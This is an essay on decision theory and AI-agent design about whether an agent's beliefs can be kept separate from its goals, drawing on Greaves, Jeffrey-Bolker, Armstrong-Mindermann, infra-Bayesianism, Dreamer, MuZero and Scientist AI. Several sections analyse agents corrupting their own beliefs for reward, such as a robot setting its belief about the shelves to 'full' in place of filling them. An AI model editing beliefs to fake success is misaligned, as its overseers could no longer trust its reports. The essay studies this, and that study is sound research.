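Optimism that doesn't change a yes-or-no choice now can still lead to a worse one when new evidence arrives. A walker who lowers their estimate of the chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.1 would have left the umbrella at home either way. But if a forecast that is right 80% of the time becomes available, a warning of rain raises the original estimate to 0.73, which is high enough to take the umbrella, and the optimistic one to only 0.31, which isn't. The optimist therefore ignores every warning and has an expected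 payoff of 6, when following the forecast would give 7. An agent can work out how much a biased belief will hurt its results only if it knows every decision that will depend on that belief.

The theory is not about people who deliberately choose their beliefs, and the evidence that people are generally optimistic is mixed. To keep an edited belief, a self-editing agent would also have to delete its memory of the edit. If it remembers raising its estimated probability of sun by 0.1, it will subtract 0.1 again, as someone would discount praise from friends chosen for their flattery. But once it deletes the memory, it can't tell which of its other beliefs it has edited, and the damage may spread well beyond its beliefs about the weather.

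### The Garden of Epistemic Imps

Perhaps an epistemic layer would be safer if it valued accuracy for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* surveys attempts to justify rules for belief by applying decision theory to beliefs. Epistemic utility measures how good a set of beliefs is from a purely epistemic point of view. In a central result, Greaves and Wallace's *Justifying conditionalization* (2006) proved that, under certain conditions, Bayesian updating is the only rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. So an agent that wanted only accuracy would also choose Bayesian updating, as long as its beliefs didn't affect the facts.

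Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013) examines cases in which a belief affects whether it is true. In one case, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success is whatever he believes it to be. Certainty of success and certainty of failure would both be perfectly accurate, so a concern for accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the belief that would keep him alive.

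Her most troublesome case is set in the Garden of Epistemic Imps. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her. Emily must settle her beliefs about all eleven children. The table uses squared error and assumes that she assigns each of the ten children the true probability of coming out.

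| Belief in the child she sees | Chance that each other child comes out | Error about the child she sees | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily's beliefs are most accurate overall if she denies what she plainly sees, because the other ten children will then certainly come out and she can be certain that they will. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, accepting the bribe makes her beliefs more accurate overall whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Greaves found that a version of epistemic decision theory modelled on causal decision theory gives sensible answers in most of her cases, but that no version she considered handles cases like this one.

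Some philosophers reply that epistemic utility should measure only how well a belief fits the facts, not how the belief changes them. Taking the facts as given, Emily should be certain that the child is there, and she should have a credence of 0.5 that each of the others will come out, since that is the chance. A stop-gradient has the same effect on a learner. Critics of epistemic utility arguments see this reply as a concession. They point out that the standard arguments rely on different notions of expected utility from those of ordinary decision theory, and that the familiar norms don't follow from the ordinary notions.

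Others answer that the table leaves out most of what Emily gets wrong. If she denies that the first child is there, she is also wrong about every claim that depends on it, such as the claim that the first and second children are both outside. There are 2¹¹ possible combinations of children indoors and out, and each claim is true in some combinations and false in the rest. If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of a combination that isn't the real one, so she is completely wrong about half of all possible claims about the children, and her average squared error is 0.5. If she refuses, it is about 0.25. Refusing then gives her the lower error, but only because every claim counts equally, including thousands that nobody would think of. If Emily cared mainly about the eleven simple claims, taking the bribe would again give her the lower error.

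An agent could also accept the bribe. The *Counterfactualism Handout* argues against the more common view that people should believe whatever is true or likely on their evidence, and defends a norm that critics suspect permits such trades.

For the two-level picture, Emily's case is a good reason to take Demski's restatement seriously. A layer that pursued accuracy as a goal would stop believing the child was there in order to make ten other predictions more accurate. The instrumental layer would then lack the belief it needs to avoid tripping over the child. A layer that just corrects each belief by its own error would still register the child, and so would the calculator Byrnes had in mind, since a calculator doesn't return one wrong sum in order to get ten others right.

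### Are there enough reasons to be accurate?

Philosophers have a related dispute about why people should follow epistemic norms, such as believing in proportion to the evidence. Epistemic instrumentalists think people should follow them because doing so is useful. In 2003, Thomas Kelly raised the influential objection, now known as the too-few-reasons objection, that these norms seem to apply even when following them serves none of a person's goals. Someone who overhears the ending of a film they were hoping to enjoy has good reason to believe what they heard, even though they would rather not. If the norms applied only because following them was useful, this person would have no such reason.

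Many instrumentalists have tried to find a goal that everyone always has. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, rejects this approach and gives up the claim that epistemic norms always apply. He compares accuracy with health. People who have no interest in health for its own sake still need it for a career, a relationship or a game of basketball, so their reasons to be healthy persist as their other goals change. Willoughby calls health an embedded goal. Someone can have an embedded goal without knowing it. For example, a child who wants to win at chess needs to control the centre of the board, even if nobody has told them so.

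He lists six overlapping ways in which following epistemic norms is useful. Accurate beliefs help with almost any task. Even a trivial fact, such as the state beverage of Delaware, could matter one day, for example on a quiz show. Being careful about small things maintains the habit for large ones. Many people want to deserve the trust of others, which requires reliable judgement. Someone who denied that there were cars on the road would soon lose their friends' respect, unless they were very good at hiding that belief. Some people belong to groups, such as research communities, whose goals require following epistemic norms.

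Kelly's objection is about what people have reason to believe, so it could be correct without showing how a self-editing agent would behave. An agent that doesn't care about epistemic norms for their own sake will follow the useful ones, however many others there are. But the gaps Kelly points to matter, because Good's theorem guarantees only that evidence does no harm. If a belief will never affect a decision, the agent loses nothing by corrupting it and will do so for even the smallest benefit.

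Willoughby's list suggests that such beliefs are rare, because it is hard to know in advance what will matter. However, some of his reasons depend on human limitations. People who bend the rules in small matters may find it hard to stop, and few can keep up an elaborate pretence. An agent that can edit one belief without weakening its habits, and say one thing while believing another, would not have those reasons. It would still have the first two reasons on the list, which are closest to Good's theorem.

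### Keeping or removing the protection

Whether an agent able to rewrite itself would keep its beliefs protected depends heavily on what its goals are about. Suppose Ned could decide whether to let reward retrain his eyesight, in the case where only 5% of missed spiders bite. He should agree if he minds being frightened as well as being bitten, because the frights are worse for him than the bites would be, but he should refuse if he minds only the bites, because seeing spiders then does him no harm. When an agent's goals include its own feelings, its reward signal or the contents of its beliefs, knowing something will often be bad in itself by those goals. The agent will then protect its beliefs only as long as the benefits of accuracy outweigh that harm.

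A goal about the outside world is safer, but the agent must also evaluate changes to itself correctly. Suppose full shelves are worth 10 to the warehouse robot, and the effort of filling them subtracts 3. The robot could instead set its belief about the shelves to "full", which subtracts nothing. If it judges each plan by what it now predicts will happen to the shelves, filling them is worth 7 and editing the belief is worth 0. If it judges each plan by what it will believe afterwards, filling them is still worth 7, but editing the belief is worth 10. Hibbard's proposal to compute reward from an agent's beliefs therefore works only if the agent uses its present beliefs when it considers changing them.

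Agents that modify themselves by trial and error don't make that comparison. Schmidhuber's method keeps a change as long as average reward has not fallen below the lifetime average. If 20% of missed spiders bite but the harm arrives after the evaluation, blindness to spiders will look purely beneficial, even though the bites do twice as much harm as the frights. The agent will keep the change, and may never undo it if it can't connect the later harm with the spiders it missed.

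The protection is most secure in an agent that has goals about the world, uses its beliefs for many different decisions and can foresee what an edit would do. Such an agent would build an accurate epistemic layer into its successors for the same reason that it keeps its own, so Demski's charge doesn't hold against it. It has one goal, and its epistemic layer is a tool that learns by a different rule. It might still make exceptions for beliefs that others can read or that it will never use, and it has to identify those beliefs correctly. An agent that is still learning has a harder problem, because it needs fairly accurate beliefs to see the harm in corrupting them.

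## Can an agent's beliefs and goals be told apart at all?

Protecting an agent's beliefs from its goals makes sense only if the two are distinct. An observer can't tell them apart from a single choice, such as a person leaving an umbrella at home, but might hope to do so by knowing every choice that person would ever make.

### Reading beliefs from bets

If you can stake a prize on either rain or dry weather and you choose rain, you presumably think rain is more likely. Representation theorems generalise this idea. They show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, the agent chooses as if it had a probability function and a utility function and maximised expected utility. A typical axiom is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

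Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separates states of the world, such as rain, from outcomes, such as a wet walk. The agent cares about the outcomes, but it is uncertain about the states and can't control them. An act assigns an outcome to every state. If the agent's preferences among all possible acts satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function fits them.

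The theorem shows only that the agent acts as if it had these probabilities and utilities. Preferences can also be derived from probabilities and utilities, so the theorem gives no reason to think that preferences are more basic. The method can also miss beliefs, since someone who didn't care about any outcome would have no preferences to infer them from, but could still think that rain was likely.

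### When a prize is worth more in the rain

A bet reveals your beliefs only if the prize is worth the same to you whether or not the event you bet on happens. Suppose the prize is $20, which would pay for a taxi, and you bet on rain. The table gives two explanations for your choice.

| | Chance of rain | Value of $20 if it rains / stays dry | Staking it on rain | Staking it on dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
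| You expect rain | 0.6 | 1 / 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| You need money more in the rain | 0.4 | 1.5 / 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The expected utilities are the same in both rows, as they would be for any other bet on the weather. In general, an observer can multiply a state's probability by any positive number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. If utility can vary with the state, your bets are compatible with any chance of rain between 0 and 1.

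Savage's State Neutrality axiom doesn't rule this out. It requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and making everything 1.5 times as valuable in the rain doesn't change the order. Both rows describe the same preferences, so if those preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they do so under either description. Savage's probability function is unique only if we first assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state.

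The observer could try to avoid the problem by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "$20 on a rainy day" and "$20 on a dry day" are different outcomes. But Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states, so the agent would have to rank an act that gives it "$20 on a rainy day" if the weather is dry.

Jean Baccelli argues that any complete solution to this problem must use preferences that can't be observed in choices. For example, you may know whether you would rather have $20 on a rainy day or on a dry one. Nobody controls the weather, so nobody can offer you that choice, and an observer would have to ask you which you prefer.

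### One set of preferences, many beliefs

Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, avoids impossible acts by giving up the distinction between states, outcomes and acts. All of them are propositions, and the agent can have both a belief and a desire about each one, including propositions about what it will do. The utility of a proposition A is an average over the different ways A could be true:

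U(A) = Σ U(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

The utility of rain, for instance, is the average of the utilities of rain while you are at home and rain while you are out walking, weighted by how likely each is if it rains. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* recommends this approach for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent can have beliefs about its own actions and doesn't have to rank events it considers impossible.

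The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory in 1966. However, its probabilities are not unique. If P and U fit an agent's preferences, so do P′ and U′:

P′ = P × (cU + d)

U′ = (aU + b) ÷ (cU + d)

Here a, b, c and d are constants that meet three conditions. The quantity ad − bc must be positive, or the order of preference would be reversed. The quantity cU + d must be positive for every proposition the agent considers possible, so that no probability is zero or negative. It must also equal 1 when U is the utility of a proposition certain to be true, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If c is 0 and d is 1, the beliefs stay the same and only the zero point and unit of utility change.

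Suppose an agent faces two equally likely outcomes, worth +1 and −1. In the table, a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1, and only c varies.

| c | Probability: good / bad | Utility: good / bad |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 / 0.75 | 2 / −0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 / −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.67 / −2 |

The last row describes an optimist who thinks the good outcome is three times as likely as the bad one, but for whom the bad one would be much worse. The first row describes a pessimist who would gain more from the good outcome. All three rows give the same preferences. Any value of c between −1 and 1 is allowed, so the probability of the good outcome could be anything between 0 and 1.

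The agent's choices don't change either. Suppose one act leads to the good outcome 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the agent is equally likely to take either. The acts are worth 0.2 and −0.2. With c = 0.5, the chances of the good outcome become 82% and 67%, and the acts are worth 0.18 and −0.22. The first act is still better, because U′ always rises when U rises. Watching the agent learn doesn't help tell the two descriptions apart, because if both are updated by Bayes' rule, they still agree on every preference after each new piece of evidence.

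The probabilities become unique if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness may be one reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since they have traditionally wanted to infer beliefs from preferences alone. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right not to guarantee uniqueness, because reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't be enough to determine beliefs. The observer can get unique probabilities by also using the agent's judgements about which events are more likely. Richard Bradley gets them by adding preferences about conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match will be cancelled".

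### Beliefs and values as directions

Demski gives this result a geometric form in *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (2018). He credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who built on Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009). Nesov had written expected utility as the ratio Q/P, where P is probability and Q is probability times utility. Demski draws each event as an arrow that extends P to the right and Q upwards, so the arrow's slope is the event's expected utility. To combine two events that can't both happen, he adds their arrows.

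The agent's preferences depend only on which arrows are steeper. Rotating the whole diagram a little therefore leaves the preferences unchanged, but it changes the probabilities, because each arrow now extends a different distance to the right. So the preferences don't determine which direction is the true axis of probability.

In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The table shows the effect of his 30° rotation, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1.

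| | Probability before / after | Utility before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 / 0.11 | 1 / 3.73 |
| Left World, go right | 0.25 / 0.39 | −1 / −0.27 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 / 0.32 | −0.5 / 0.06 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.5 / 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left was worth 0.25 and going right was worth −0.25. After it, the two options are worth 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the traveller's choice is now evidence about the world. The probability of Left World used to be 50% whichever way the traveller went, and now it is 25% if they go left and 69% if they go right.

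One reader objected that a traveller who considers the choice independent of the world can rule out the rotated description. Demski accepted that the correlation is strange, but called it a counterintuitive fact about Jeffrey's theory. He said that axioms like Savage's exclude the rotation only by "cheating". The objection works if the observer knows that the traveller considers the two independent. But that is a belief, so the observer must start with some information about beliefs, as Joyce suggests.

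Another reader saw no reason to call P a probability if it is just one term of a ratio that fits the preferences. A third pointed out that financial traders routinely make a similar change. Suppose a recession has a probability of 0.3 and money is worth twice as much in a recession. Traders can set prices as if the probability were 0.6 ÷ 1.3 = 0.46 and money were always worth the same. They call 0.46 the risk-neutral probability. A trader who used it as a forecast would expect far too many recessions.

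Demski later said that much of the point, for him, was that an agent can assign an expected value to every event without having a utility function. He thinks this is closer to how people reason, since they can compare two events fairly easily but can hardly compare complete descriptions of the world.

### When the agent may be irrational

All these theorems assume that the agent's preferences are coherent. Real people forget things, plan badly and act on false beliefs, so an observer has to work out how they go wrong as well as what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't infer both from behaviour.

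They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns that reward function into a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, since a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward. For example, at least five explanations fit a walker who never takes an umbrella and often gets soaked.

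| What the walker wants | How well the walker pursues it |
|---|---|
| To stay dry | Fairly well, but underestimates the chance of rain |
| Nothing | Acts from habit alone |
| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly |
| To do anything else | As badly as possible |
| To get wet | Does whatever the first walker would do to avoid it |

More observations won't help, because the explanations predict the same behavior from the walker in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy.

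The usual advice in such cases is to apply Occam's razor and choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The middle three explanations do very well on this measure, because a program can build them from the policy with only a few extra instructions. The last explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only adds two reversals, one in the goal and one in the planner.

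They argue that the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the simplest ones, because it has to specify the walker's biases precisely. For example, how much people will pay for something can depend on an irrelevant number they have just seen, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The whole result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol.

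Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer of the walker might assume that hardly anyone wants to be soaked, which would exclude the last explanation and make it more likely that the walker misjudges the weather.

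### Probability as a measure of caring

The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation makes it hard to infer beliefs from preferences. A more radical view, which comes from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, is that probabilities are partly values. An updateless agent chooses a complete policy in advance and follows it whatever it later learns.

The standard example is counterfactual mugging. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails. An agent that updates on this has nothing to gain by paying. An updateless agent still gives the two results equal weight, so it values a policy of paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and pays. *Another Attempt to Explain UDT* describes the decision as affecting both a heads universe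 and a tails universe.

The updateless agent has seen the coin land tails, so the 0.5 weight it gives heads can't be its confidence that the coin landed heads. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai suggests that such weights might represent how much an agent cares about each possible world. These weights can replace probabilities in the expected utility formula.

Dai also considers three other readings, in which probabilities are beliefs about which possible world is real, beliefs about which of many real worlds one is in, or measures of how real each world is. He finds that all three require an agent to have a set of weights before it has observed anything, and any particular set seems arbitrary. Favouring simple worlds doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because how simple a world is depends on the language used to describe it. Dai leans towards the caring view because people are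 allowed to have arbitrary values.

A reader asked whether this would justify wishful thinking, since if no fact determines which worlds matter, people could care only about the ones where everything turns out well. Dai replied that people don't have those values, and that changing their values to feel better would be like giving every outcome infinite utility. He asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, the reader already cared more about ordinary worlds than about lucky ones.

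Dai explained wishful thinking as a reasoning error that occurs because part of the brain rewards a person for expecting good things, even when the expectation comes from faulty reasoning. This explanation is compatible with a protected epistemic layer. On the caring view, an agent's starting weights belong to its goals, but once those weights are fixed, evidence still has definite consequences. A layer that miscalculated those consequences because they were unwelcome would be corrupt in the usual sense.

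### Updating with an incomplete model

Kosoy's comment to Demski goes further, because it concerns how beliefs respond to evidence. A Bayesian agent normally needs a "grain of truth", meaning that one of its hypotheses is correct, which is unrealistic for an agent much smaller than the world it lives in. An incomplete model describes some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a set of complete models, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. A common way to choose with such a model is to pick the policy π with the best guaranteed result:

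value(π) = min over μ of E(U | μ, π)

Here μ is a complete model in the set, and E(U | μ, π) is the expected utility of the policy π if μ is correct. In Kosoy's version, a model can also belong to the set to a limited degree, and then it affects the choice only if it predicts a particularly bad result.

The following example shows why the agent's goals then affect how it should update. A bag contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent learns that it isn't yellow. The agent can then bet on red or black, and a winning bet pays 1. Before the draw, the agent knew what it would receive if the ball was yellow.

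| Payment if the ball is yellow | Guaranteed value of planning to bet on red | Guaranteed value of planning to bet on black | Later treats the chance of black as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the first row, a plan to bet on black might never pay, because there may be no black balls. In the second row, the same plan pays for every ball that isn't red, so it wins two-thirds of the time whatever the proportion of black balls. The agent should therefore plan to bet on red in the first row and on black in the second.

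To carry out its plan after learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent must act as if black had a probability of 0 in the first case and two-thirds in the second. The difference comes entirely from the payment it would have received for a yellow ball. If that payment had depended on a bet the agent would have made after seeing yellow, the update would depend on its policy too.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, have since developed these ideas into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) adds that it leads naturally to a form of updateless decision theory. Infra-Bayesianism's update rule keeps track of the utility the agent would have received if it had observed something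 else, as the example requires. Researchers have since applied the theory to practical reinforcement learning, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares infra-Bayesian agents with standard ones.

This is an exception to the rule that only evidence should change beliefs. The agent with the larger payment is protecting its whole plan against the worst case, rather than thinking black more likely because it wants black. In this example, the agent could also keep the two layers apart by storing the original set of models, which doesn't depend on any payment, and using it to choose its whole plan before the draw. Its goals affect the set only when it replaces the original with an updated one that has to lead to the same choices. Planning for every possible observation in advance would be impractical in a complicated world,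 so a real agent might have to accept beliefs that partly depend on its goals.

### What makes a probability a belief?

The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation can turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.75, but it doesn't change how often events happen. If the two outcomes in the example are equally likely, forecasts of 0.75 will have an average squared error of about 0.31, compared with 0.25 for forecasts of 0.5. A predictor trained to reduce this error will therefore settle at 0.5, even though the agent's preferences fit both numbers equally well. Elliott's *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* similarly argues that two descriptions can agree on every preference without being psychologically equivalent, because they may represent the agent's credences very differently.

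However, a good record can't be what makes something a belief, because then nobody could ever have a corrupted belief. The walker in the earlier example lowers the chance of rain from 0.6 to 0.4 because they dislike umbrellas. An observer who always credited the walker with the most accurate probability would say that the walker still believed 0.6, and would explain the missing umbrella by the walker's preferences.

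It is better to identify beliefs by how they form and what they do, and then judge them by their track record. In an agent with a separate predictor, the beliefs are the predictor's outputs, which change in response to errors and which the planner uses to choose actions. To test whether these beliefs are protected from the agent's goals, an engineer can change the reward while keeping the evidence the same. If a prediction changes, such as the estimated chance of rain, the goals have influenced it. This method relies on an assumption about what counts as a belief, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, but it also uses information about the agent's internals, which the observer in their paper doesn't have.

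A record is less useful for events that happen only once. An agent's starting probabilities have no record at all, so Dai's view is hardest to refute for them. An agent is also harder to inspect when nobody designed its parts, though a statistical test can check whether a language model's answers are consistent with a single underlying belief.

Some agents may have no separate beliefs. One example is the REINFORCE agent that learned to choose action A by adjusting a single number. An observer could say that it believed action A would bring more reward, or that it had come to prefer A. Nothing inside the agent would make one description more accurate than the other, so an engineer would have no separate belief to protect.

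## Can a belief-forming system do without goals?

An engineer who builds a separate belief-forming part still has to decide what it will form beliefs about. No finite reasoner can consider everything, so something must choose which questions it takes up, which observations it makes and how long it spends on each calculation. The warehouse robot could count the boxes on its shelves or the bricks in the wall behind them. Both counts could be accurate, but only the first would help it fill the shelves.

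Demski sees a dilemma here, because these choices are practical and the epistemic layer needs protection from practical concerns. A layer cut off from every goal would waste most of its effort, but one guided by goals might lose its independence.

### The price of thinking

Good's theorem is about free evidence, but thinking always takes time. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each calculation as an action that an agent should take only if it is worth the cost. The value of a computation is the improvement the agent expects in its decision, minus what the computation costs:

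value of computation = E[value of the best action afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost

Suppose a chess program is choosing between three moves. It estimates that A would win 60% of the time, B 55% and C 20%. It can examine one move more closely, but the clock time used would lower its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. Each examination has two possible results, which are equally likely.

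| Move examined | New estimate | Gain in the decision | Value of the computation | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 or 0.58 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.70 or 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.0225 |
| C | 0.40 or 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.04 |

If the program examines B, half the time it will switch to a move that wins 70% of the time, and otherwise it will still play A. Its expected winning chance rises to 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.65. A program designed only for accuracy would examine C first, because that would improve its estimates most. But C can't become the best move, so examining it wouldn't raise the program's chance of winning.

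Working out the value of a computation also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. Russell and Wefald avoided an endless regress with shortcuts, such as valuing each step as if the program had to move immediately afterwards. This can make a program stop too early. Suppose one look at B would only bring its estimate to 0.59 or 0.51, but a second look after the better result would bring it to 0.79 or 0.39. Neither result of the first look would change the move, so the shortcut gives that look a value of −0.02. A plan that includes the second look after the better result is worth about 0.02, after subtracting for the time the looks take.

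The program's goal determines which move it examines but does not affect what it finds. This suggests that a system could escape Demski's dilemma by using its goals only to choose which questions to investigate.

### When the questions bias the picture

Suppose a charity has to judge 100 proposals, half of which would work. Its first assessment is right 80% of the time, so it accepts 40 good proposals and 10 bad ones, and rejects 40 bad ones and 10 good ones. It has time to reassess 50 of them, and the second assessment is always right. The charity hopes for good proposals, so it reassesses the 50 it rejected.

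| Which 50 it reassesses | Proposals accepted | Bad ones accepted | Good ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those it rejected | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| A random half | 50 | 5 | 5 |

Both methods leave ten mistakes, but under the first, all ten are conclusions the charity hoped were true. Every assessment was honest, and the charity's hopes affected only which proposals it reassessed. Stopping a calculation as soon as it gives a welcome result skews the remaining mistakes in the same way.

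The charity can correct its estimate without changing which questions it asks. A proposal accepted after one look has an 80% chance of working, and one accepted after two looks is certain to work. If the charity keeps track of how many looks each proposal got, it will expect 50 × 0.8 + 10 = 50 working proposals, the correct number. The epistemic layer therefore needs a record of how the agent chose its questions, as it did when the household's planner skipped checks on the accounts.

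Even a complete record doesn't help if the questions compete for a predictor's limited capacity. Suppose an app predicts traffic jams, which happen on 80% of weekdays and 20% of weekend days, but can store only one probability for both. If its developers train it to reduce squared error on equal numbers of weekday and weekend questions, it will settle at 0.5. If nine in ten questions are about weekdays, it will settle at 0.74, and its weekend forecasts will be much worse. An app that could store two probabilities would get both right whatever the mix. Real predictors have far more capacity than this app, but still much too little to answer every question perfectly.

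If a predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, the way a question is asked can also affect the answer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether language models' probability judgements obey the law of total probability, the same identity that stops a Bayesian agent from expecting new evidence to shift its beliefs in a favourable direction on average. Suppose a predictor gives a rocket launch a 70% chance of success when asked directly. It also gives clear weather a 60% chance, and puts the chance of success at 90% in clear weather and 20% otherwise. The last three figures imply a 62% chance of success (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62). A planner that wanted the launch to go ahead could get the higher number by asking the direct question.

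### Learning what will happen or what it is worth

Goals can determine almost everything a world model represents, but they have less influence in Dreamer, a reinforcement learning agent that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019. Dreamer's world model compresses each image into a compact internal state, predicts the next state after an action, and learns to reconstruct the image and the reward from that state. An actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward, then train on sequences that the model generates. Their learning signals don't flow back into the world model, so training the actor to get more reward doesn't push the model to predict more reward.

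MuZero, which DeepMind introduced the same year, learns a model that predicts only the reward, the value of each situation and the moves that its own search will favour. It doesn't learn to reconstruct its observations, and its internal states don't have to correspond to anything in the environment as long as those predictions are right. Without being given the rules, MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

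In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a name to what such a model needs. Two models are value equivalent if they agree on what actions are worth, even if they disagree about what will happen. For each action, this means they give the same result for:

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, p is the model's probability of each next situation s′, and v is a value function. The agreement has to hold for a chosen set of policies and value functions. Fewer models qualify as the set grows. If the set includes every policy and every value function, only a correct model of the environment qualifies.

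Suppose a courier robot earns 10 for each parcel it delivers. A lift takes it to floor 3 or floor 7 with equal probability, and both floors accept parcels. A model in which the lift always goes to floor 7 is value equivalent to the correct one, because the robot earns 10 either way. The robot can also take the stairs to floor 7, which uses energy worth 3. Now suppose floor 3 stops accepting parcels.

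| | Lift, according to a correct model | Lift, according to the value-equivalent model | Stairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both floors accept parcels | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Only floor 7 accepts parcels | 5 | 10 | 7 |

With the correct model, the robot switches to the stairs as soon as it learns of the change, while with the other model it keeps taking the lift and earns 5 on average until deliveries that earn less than predicted correct the model. That model was right about everything it had learned to predict, but it had learned only what the old goal required, so the mistake isn't wishful thinking.

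MuZero shows a similar weakness when only the policy changes. Jinke He and colleagues found in 2023 that its learned models were poor at evaluating policies unlike those the agent had already followed, which limits how much planning can improve the agent's policy. Learning to predict observations can help even if the goal stays the same. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues trained a version of MuZero to also predict its own encoding of the next screen. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it averaged about 1.9 times the human score. Without the added prediction task, the average fell by more than half.

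Dreamer keeps more of its knowledge when its goal changes. In 2020, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues let a Dreamer-style agent explore without reward, then gave it tasks. It did almost as well as an agent that had received rewards from the start. A version of Dreamer published in *Nature* in 2025 handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. Hafner's team blocked different learning signals from shaping the world model and found that performance depended mostly on the signal from reconstructing observations, and much less on the signal from predicting reward.

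Because of this breadth, a model that learns to reconstruct images may use most of its capacity on the background and miss a ball that covers only 4 pixels of a 64 × 64 image, or 0.1% of it. MuZero's training doesn't require it to represent the background.

Goals also influence Dreamer's world model through its data, because the actor decides where to go. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage, since an agent's own experience makes its model more accurate where decisions depend on it. They judge a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. MuZero's narrow model can be excellent by that standard, but the two-level picture adds a second test, which is whether the beliefs would survive a change of goals.

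### A predictor on its own

Dreamer and MuZero both combine a predictor with something that acts. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building only the predictor, which they call Scientist AI. The lead author, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, the non-profit that is developing it.

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data and estimates the probability of each. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is correct. If one theory has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that a drug works, and the only other theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance, the machine should return 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The machine keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across them.

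Bengio and his co-authors say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is meant to have only intelligence in full. Its affordances are limited because it can only output probabilities. Its training objective has a single best solution, which leaves it no freedom to choose an answer for its effects, though in practice training only approximates that solution.

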